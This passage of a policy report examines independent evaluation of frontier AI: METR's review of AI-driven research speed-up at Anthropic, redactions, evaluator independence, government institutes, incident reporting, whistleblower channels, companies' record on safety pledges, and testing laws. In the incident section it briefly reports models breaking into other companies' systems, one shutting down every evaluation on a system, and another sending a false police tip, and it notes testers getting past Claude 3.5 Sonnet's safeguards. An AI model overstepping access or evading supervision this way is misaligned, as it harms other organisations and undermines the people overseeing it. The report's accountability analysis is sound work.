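The 1.4 figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later jump look bigger than it was. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. It thought causes besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest.

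Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments may produce nothing useful.

This bears on Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which requires at least double the normal rate. The index's confidence interval extends well above and below 2, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning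 threshold.

Reading internal documents revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that no test of the models would have shown. In the public version of its August report, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own figures suggested.

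METR published its review five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced that decision, though Anthropic had warned investors of the possibility before the review was published.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions at a general level and list the kinds of evidence removed.

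Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The trade secrets objection is stronger here than in most industries. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the danger that METR was studying. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation, and the public can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

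A second reader with no commercial stake could help. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment, thought Congress should want to see the full version and endorsed a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold sensitive details from the public, but say they should still share those details with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

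METR had also worked with redactions the year before, when Anthropic gave it both the full and the redacted drafts of the report assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator with both drafts can at least judge whether the cuts would mislead a reader.

### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from the evaluator METR "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. Six METR employees now have equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees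 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. This is METR's usual arrangement with developers, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided it with access and usage credits. The credits seem a minor worry. Dependence on access is a much bigger one, because a company can stop inviting an evaluator and leave it with little to evaluate.

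*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

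METR's published work suggests that these ties have not stopped it from criticizing developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and too many poorly designed questions to provide much evidence about risk. In November, METR again disagreed with Anthropic in public. But METR has acknowledged that its 2025 review methods would not have worked against a developer that was trying to game them.

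Gyges is right about authority. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor over an unwelcome finding. METR can publish its disagreement and report that a company has cut off its access, but it can't make the company do anything.

American companies have since promised to use outside auditors more widely. President Trump and technology executives signed an accord on 29 September in which the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The heads of Google and Meta attended the meeting, although neither company signed the Paris Call. The promise is voluntary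 and seems to cover only part of the problem. If someone tricks a model into helping with a bioweapon, that may count as a failure to behave as intended, but the case is harder to classify if the designers never thought about bioweapons.

Auditors also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about verification before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, proposes publishing the evidence as well as the verdict, so that other researchers can debate the evidence and standards can develop.

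That is hard to reconcile with METR publishing mostly verdicts six weeks later. A verdict from people who saw the evidence is still worth more than the company's word, but it does little to help other researchers develop better methods.

### Security, delay and the shortage of evaluators

Every organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models and ran up large costs. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and increased its spending on security. Letting evaluators work on the company's own equipment, as Anthropic now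 does, reduces the risk because fewer copies of the material leave the company. It also lets the company see what the evaluators examine.

Delay is a more serious objection to reviews just before release. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, more than twice the time between OpenAI's August warning about Astra and the model's release. A company that had to wait eleven weeks before each release would fall behind competitors that didn't. Evaluators embedded in the company can start while the model is still in training and may need only a short final check. This is probably the best practical argument for embedding them, even if it makes them less independent.

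There are also too few qualified people. METR's review took two and a half staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If all twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had two such reviews a year, they would need 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 people working 45 weeks each. METR was looking at one kind of risk, so covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control as well might take a hundred people. Many industries employ far more inspectors than that, but AI evaluators need to understand frontier models well, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

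### Government institutes

Governments could solve some of these problems. They can keep secrets, they don't need a company's goodwill to survive, and they could in principle stop a release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley in 2023. According to the UK government's summary, the institute's first task was to prepare its tests for the models expected the following year.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government gave the institute no legal power to demand a model or block a release, so it relies on companies to provide models voluntarily. This arrangement has still allowed it to test several important models early, including Astra. Companies often publish the results in their system cards.

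The American institute began in a similar way. In August 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, the American testers got past the built-in safeguards they tried. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings about four weeks later, so the public was already using the model before it learned how weak the safeguards were. The release was not necessarily reckless, because Anthropic did not think the model had abilities dangerous enough to require stronger protection.

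The American arrangements are now much harder to follow. A June 2026 executive order set up a second route, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes:

1. National security agencies design a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's results make it a "covered frontier model".
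3. The government asks the developer for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days come before the release to partners, so a general release would presumably come later. A month is far longer than Apollo had with Astra. But participation is voluntary, and the arrangement gives the government no power to hold back a model if its developer refuses to wait.

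The White House finished the detailed framework on 3 August, weeks after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The framework covers hacking ability, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It leaves out most of the dangers in the international statements, including biological weapons. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start, Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It had still not released the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

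Some secrecy makes sense for a hacking test, because an attacker could learn from the tasks and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. There seems to be less reason to keep the rules for taking part secret, or the existence of a deadline. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time, but the agencies would still make the final decision.

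The civilian institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has meanwhile lost some of its independence. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The new name probably follows from President Trump's September instruction that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November, the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

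An administration that wants its country's companies to win an AI race has a reason to play down bad test results, even if the institute that reports to its political staff runs good tests. If the institute publishes nothing, nobody outside can tell whether results are being played down. President Trump has also said he is considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do.

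### The network of institutes

Institutes and offices from ten governments launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the Paris Call.

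The members mainly develop testing methods together. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore's institute, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both people and AI models graded the answers.

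The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. How often the AI graders agreed with human graders also varied, so a company that tests many languages with automated grading could miss failures in some of them. The testers found that translators had to adapt prompts to local culture, because a literal translation might not describe a realistic threat. A national institute working alone would have struggled to learn this, since few have native speakers of ten languages.

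However, anyone can download an open-weight model, so the exercise did not show whether members would share access to an unreleased model or the results of secret tests. At Bletchley, governments had planned to share results with other countries where people would use the model, if they could do so safely. Shared results would be the most useful thing the network could offer a country like Kenya, which has no frontier developer. The September Call similarly asks that countries in all regions have access to "trusted evaluation". The Paris signatories recognise only that networks like this one can make results more comparable and accessible.

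### What companies tell the public

Most of what the public learns about a model comes from the system card its developer publishes. OpenAI's system card for Astra reported both failures and successes, and included outsiders' findings alongside the company's own. But developers decide what to include and have no standard layout to follow, so readers comparing two companies' models often find different tests, or the same test run differently.

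The G7 governments wanted more consistent reporting, and their Hiroshima code asks organisations to publish each significant system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to work towards sharing information about incidents with governments, researchers and one another. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, launched a framework to show whether organisations were following the code. Thirteen companies promised at the start to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NTT. Twenty organisations reported in the first round.

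The reports are answers to a seven-part questionnaire. Organisations describe how they identify risks, how they manage them and secure their systems, what they publish, how they handle incidents, how they label AI-made content, what safety research they fund, and how they try to benefit society. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

The questions are about the organisation, so a reader can learn from a report that a company does red-teaming but not what the red team found in a given model. This makes the reports more useful for comparing companies' stated practices than for judging whether a particular release was safe. Journalists and former employees can also compare a company's public statements in the report with what it actually did.

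The Paris signatories want to add to these sources. In the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they make several promises about information, some of which build on what already exists.

| Paris Call | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format | System cards, OECD reports | A standard format, and a rule for what counts as sensitive |
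| Create a public repository, perhaps of tests and their results | Free testing software from the UK's institute, many public benchmarks | A host, a budget and a starting date |
| Deploy rapid alert systems for emerging threats | National cybersecurity teams, an information-sharing agreement among leading US developers | A shared classification of AI incidents |
| Offer secure channels for whistleblowers | A reporting tool run by the EU's AI Office | Channels in every signatory country |

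The repository could help small institutes most, because they could run tests that better-funded institutes had already built. It could also help attackers if it contained a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. Software companies handle a similar problem by fixing a flaw before they publish the details. That would work for a model that the developer runs itself, but not for an open-weight model, since the copies people have already downloaded would keep the flaw.

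### What counts as a serious incident

The September Call asks for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" without defining them. The Paris signatories refer to serious cyber and "AI control" incidents, and see value in agreeing on how to classify them.

The OECD already has definitions they could use. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment. A serious incident involves the gravest of these harms, such as a death. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident but didn't.

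These definitions do not fit the events of 2026 well. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police did little harm, so it would hardly count as serious. When Claude Mythos Preview shut down every evaluation on a system instead of one, it mostly harmed Anthropic's own work. The break-in at Hugging Face affected another company, but it might still fall short of the most serious category if nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Yet in each case a model did something its developer had not intended, and the same behaviour could be disastrous in a more powerful model with more access.

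The Paris text handles this better, because it also covers "material precursor signals of serious harm". That definition would cover a model that escapes its test environment but does no damage. It could also produce more reports than anyone can read. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra only rarely in the replayed coding tasks, but a developer with millions of users could see such flags every day. Governments would need some cut-off for reporting, for instance that a model got into someone else's system, acted to avoid supervision, or showed an ability that its developer had ruled out.

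Alerts would also need a deadline. An alert that arrives after two months, as Anthropic's report of the Philadelphia tip did, won't stop another company's model from doing the same thing in the meantime. Aviation and cybersecurity have separate deadlines for a first notice and a full explanation, so a company can report an incident before it understands what went wrong.

Companies may fear that reporting an incident will bring lawsuits or bad publicity, and those that look hardest for problems will have the most to report. The Paris signatories don't address this problem. One remedy would be to let companies report minor incidents confidentially and publicly disclose only serious ones. Outsiders can then check the serious cases, as METR did when it investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident.

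### Whistleblowers

Some facts will come out only if an employee reveals them. Anthropic's August report, for example, had a private version that staff could read but the public could not. An evaluator also had access to that version, but most companies have no embedded evaluators.

In Paris, governments committed to offer "secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds, a sensible standard because it protects people who are honestly mistaken. Restricting the channels to systemic risks is less helpful, because an engineer who knows that the company skipped a test may not know whether that creates a systemic risk.

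Developers promised less. They recognise the importance of internal governance with reporting lines that "protect internal researchers", but don't promise not to punish someone who goes to a government. Employees have had reason to worry, because OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public.

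The biggest gap is geographical, because most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, which did not sign. An engineer in San Francisco could send a warning to a Canadian or French authority, which could keep the engineer's name secret. But if an American employer discovered the name, the authority could do little to stop the employer from firing or suing the engineer. The authority might also have no power to demand the documents that would prove the warning right.

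## Whether companies have kept their pledges

### The White House commitments

The most detailed check on AI companies' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored sixteen companies on eight commitments to the Biden administration, a set that predates all of the international statements. Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team major new models, protect the models' weights, and publish reports on what the models can and can't do.

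The White House didn't say what would count as keeping these promises, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for the answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so this is respectable but not high. The researchers blamed the disagreements largely on ambiguous wording in the commitments.

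The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple did worst, with 4 (13 per cent). Scores varied just as much between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Several companies passed automatically because they make neither |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities, but only 5 reported safety evaluations |
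| Research risks to society | 55% | Only 2 showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information | 53% | Only 2 had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only 2 covered every risk the White House listed |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 scored zero |
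| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | The lower figure gives Palantir zero, the higher one full marks |

The results for testing are poor. Seven companies documented red-teaming by their own staff, eight documented red-teaming by outsiders, and six documented neither. The companies were much better at describing what their models can do, which also helps them market the models.

The average score of 53 per cent reflects what companies disclosed, so it doesn't mean that they broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company could keep the other seven in private and still score zero on them. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a detailed account of the defences could help a thief.

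The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues had to accept the companies' documents as accurate, and they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

A year after the first commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues recount that the magazine also found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or public reporting. It is reassuring that the two checks agree, but both relied on what companies said about themselves.

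### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of 10 February 2025. The twenty signatories' record, mostly from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, looks like this:

| Outcome | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by about the deadline | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
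| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | 1 | xAI |
| A different kind of document | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document is a framework for managing severe risks.

Some of the missing companies have partial excuses. The UK government added the last four signatories, including 01.AI and MiniMax, to its official list on 7 February, so those two may have had only days to write a framework. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, and some signatories may not build any.

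These excuses don't apply to Mistral or Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and rank among the leading developers in their regions. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral may well have one, since it has signed an EU code of practice that requires it to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, but in Seoul it promised to publish its framework.

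Some companies also published frameworks that left out part of what they had promised to include. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories on every component of the pledge and found that ten had failed to meet at least one. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Six companies got an F, probably the six with no framework. Meta and xAI were among those that had published something incomplete.

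### How the frameworks score

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Firm promises earned higher scores than phrases like "may consider". Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

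These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, but a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long used risk committees and internal auditors. On some criteria, every framework was weak. For example, none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

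Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had promised, not whether the promises were wise or had been kept. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which came third with 24 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its July 2026 index. The 37 indicators ranged from testing to whistleblowing and military use, and the experts used evidence up to 3 June. No company scored higher than a C+.

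| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Wording of its framework | Experts' overall grade, 2026 | Experts' grade for its framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | D |
| Zhipu | Did not sign | No framework | D- | D- |
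| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F | F |

The numbers in different columns aren't comparable. Anthropic scores 80 per cent in one column and 34 per cent in another because showing some activity under a general pledge is much easier than meeting the standards of the nuclear industry.

The ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the rest, but differ on Meta and Google. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google because Meta's framework describes in more detail how a model could lead to a catastrophe, while Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. The institute's experts also counted research and testing, and put Google well ahead. Their ranking is therefore more useful than SaferAI's for learning how a company behaves, though SaferAI's is the better guide to what it has promised.

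The Future of Life Institute's grading is odd in places. The institute gives Zhipu a D- for a framework the company hasn't published, largely as credit for the Chinese regulations it has to follow. The indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether its people backed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still test its models well. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report.

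It is harder to say whether companies are getting better or worse, because the organizations grading them have changed their methods. Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose, but the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. In July 2025, TIME reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower with SaferAI than in October 2024. SaferAI had stopped counting documents other than the frameworks, which may explain some of the fall.

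### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised the White House that it would report on all major new models above a certain level of capability. On 25 March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available and described it as its most capable model yet. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card, a document similar to a system card.

Google's first report came almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testing, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document on its evaluations. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, TIME reported. The company now mentioned outside testers but did not identify them.

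In an open letter in August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises and asked it to reaffirm its commitment to AI safety and define clearly when it considers a model deployed, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Without a clear definition, a company that doesn't count a public trial as deployment can delay its report until the trial ends.

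Google DeepMind replied through TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research. But it gave the institute access only after the release.

How much of this broke a promise is debatable. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones set a deadline for reporting after a release. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before release, and Google may have done so but written up the results late. The institute received the model after release, so its findings could not affect the decision to release it, but the Seoul companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

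PauseAI's strongest charge is that Google broke its promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google did not say in its reports whether any government had tested the model, and it did not answer when reporters asked. This looks like a real breach, and it lasted until Google replied to TIME about five months after the release.

### xAI's two frameworks

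xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft, then weakened it in the final version six months later. Stelling and colleagues compared the two. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, it said only that it "may" give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency became "may notify". xAI also removed specific capability thresholds.

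xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between the two versions. Stelling and colleagues, citing the tracking site AI Lab Watch, report that the model's results on hacking tests were above the thresholds in the draft. Under the draft, outsiders could have asked what xAI was doing about this, but the version published a month later dropped the thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

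xAI does not seem to have answered these criticisms. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording, and xAI did not return the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. It could argue that a draft binds nobody. But a company can't easily count a draft as meeting the February deadline and also say that it never adopted what the draft contained. If the draft was xAI's framework, the Seoul commitments required it to explain the changes in public.

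One strength of the final version is that xAI promised to protect employees who report noncompliance, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to the public. Stelling and colleagues scored this promise at 75 per cent and OpenAI's similar protections at 25 per cent.

### Broken, vague and rewritten promises

Mistral and Zhipu most clearly broke their pledges. Both agreed to publish a specific document by a specific date and didn't. Few other pledges are specific enough for a breach to be so clear. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card is nearly as clear a breach, since the company had said it would share results.

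Many of the pledges are too vague to break. When OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, it argued that the model was "not a frontier model" because its own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This was defensible, because the Seoul companies had defined frontier AI as matching or exceeding the most advanced models. But under that reading, a company could release a powerful and widely used model without a report as long as it had a better one. Fortune reported that AI safety researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as too brief, but the Seoul text sets no minimum length or content for such reports.

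The frameworks have the same weakness. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify. If a company promises to keep risks "acceptable" without saying what that means, nobody can show that it has broken that promise.

Companies have also rewritten promises before they had to act on them. Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0 of its framework, it replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and gave no number. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes either.

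The most important pledge that companies have rewritten is the promise to pause. Anthropic dropped its general promise in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs. Its reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost". Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative.

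Stelling and colleagues cite the reasons Anthropic published as evidence that companies can be open about such changes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, all three made their support conditional on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to stop first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

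Companies sometimes revise their policies without weakening them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, and some of the changes were clarifications. But a company can also rewrite a promise just as it becomes inconvenient, and an outsider who checks only the current version will see no violation.

Counting broken promises favours companies that promise little. DeepSeek signed no commitments in Seoul and has no framework, so it has no such promise to break. Anthropic made unusually specific promises and has had to defend every change to them. The institute still gave Anthropic a C+ and DeepSeek an F, which seems fairer than judging them by broken promises alone.

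### Practices that have spread

The best evidence in the companies' favour is the spread of the frameworks. No company had one before September 2023. According to METR, three of the sixteen original signatories had one before the Seoul summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ten of those sixteen have since published one, including xAI.

Most of the frameworks also have some substance. Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. This part of a framework bears most directly on testing before release, because a test can prevent a harmful release only if someone has to act on the result.

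The leading companies also do more than publish frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with testing versions of their models without the usual safeguards, working with outside testers, and paying people who find flaws. Meta's reward programme now covers some catastrophic risks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that they had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what.

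Anthropic also keeps a public page listing its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other companies, although such a page contains only the company's own account.

These practices are far from universal. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports under the G7's Hiroshima process, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations were adopting responsible AI policies and more countries were setting up safety institutes, but that progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

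### What the pledges caused

There is only weak evidence that the pledges caused the improvements, or that the failures happened because the pledges were voluntary.

The best evidence that a pledge had an effect is that several companies published their frameworks within days of the Paris summit, probably in part because of the deadline. But the deadline may have affected only when they published. The median score was 18 per cent, so the deadline evidently did not make them write strong frameworks.

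Companies that were already careful may also have been more willing to sign. In the White House study, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The early group had only two more months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that its practices already fitted the commitments better. Comparing signatories with other companies has the same problem. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign in Seoul and have no frameworks, but Zhipu signed and has none either.

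Wang and colleagues also scored each company only once, so they can't tell how much its score changed after it made the commitments. A company that scored 80 per cent at the end of 2024, for example, might have scored 75 per cent beforehand, in which case the commitments can have added very little, or 30 per cent, in which case they might have added a great deal.

At the same time, models became more dangerous, which gave companies their own reasons to test them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States also began to require frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks companies published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines.

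The failures are just as hard to interpret. Companies that weakened their promises might have done so sooner, or more quietly, if they had not made them in public. If Anthropic had never said it would pause, it would not have had to explain why it no longer would. But Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. If lawmakers waited because of that illusion, the pledges may have done some harm, but nobody has measured that either.

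## Laws that require testing

Some lawmakers acted before it was clear whether the pledges would work. The EU, California, New York, South Korea and China have all adopted rules that affect testing, but the rules differ a lot in how much testing they require.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Must they test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Yes, for systemic risks |
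| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Only as far as their own frameworks say so |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | As in California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, fines on hold | Companies whose systems exceed a computing limit | They must assess risks, but the law names no tests |
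| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Yes, mainly for banned content |

### Which models the EU's law covers

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The company responsible is legally called the "provider" and is usually the developer.

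The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, roughly the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. The threshold in California, New York and South Korea is 10²⁶, which the same chips would take about 290 days to reach.

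A computing limit lets a company know before training whether it will have to comply. But it is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The Commission can therefore also designate a model that falls below the limit, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can change the limit. A provider whose model exceeds the limit can argue that the model is an exception.

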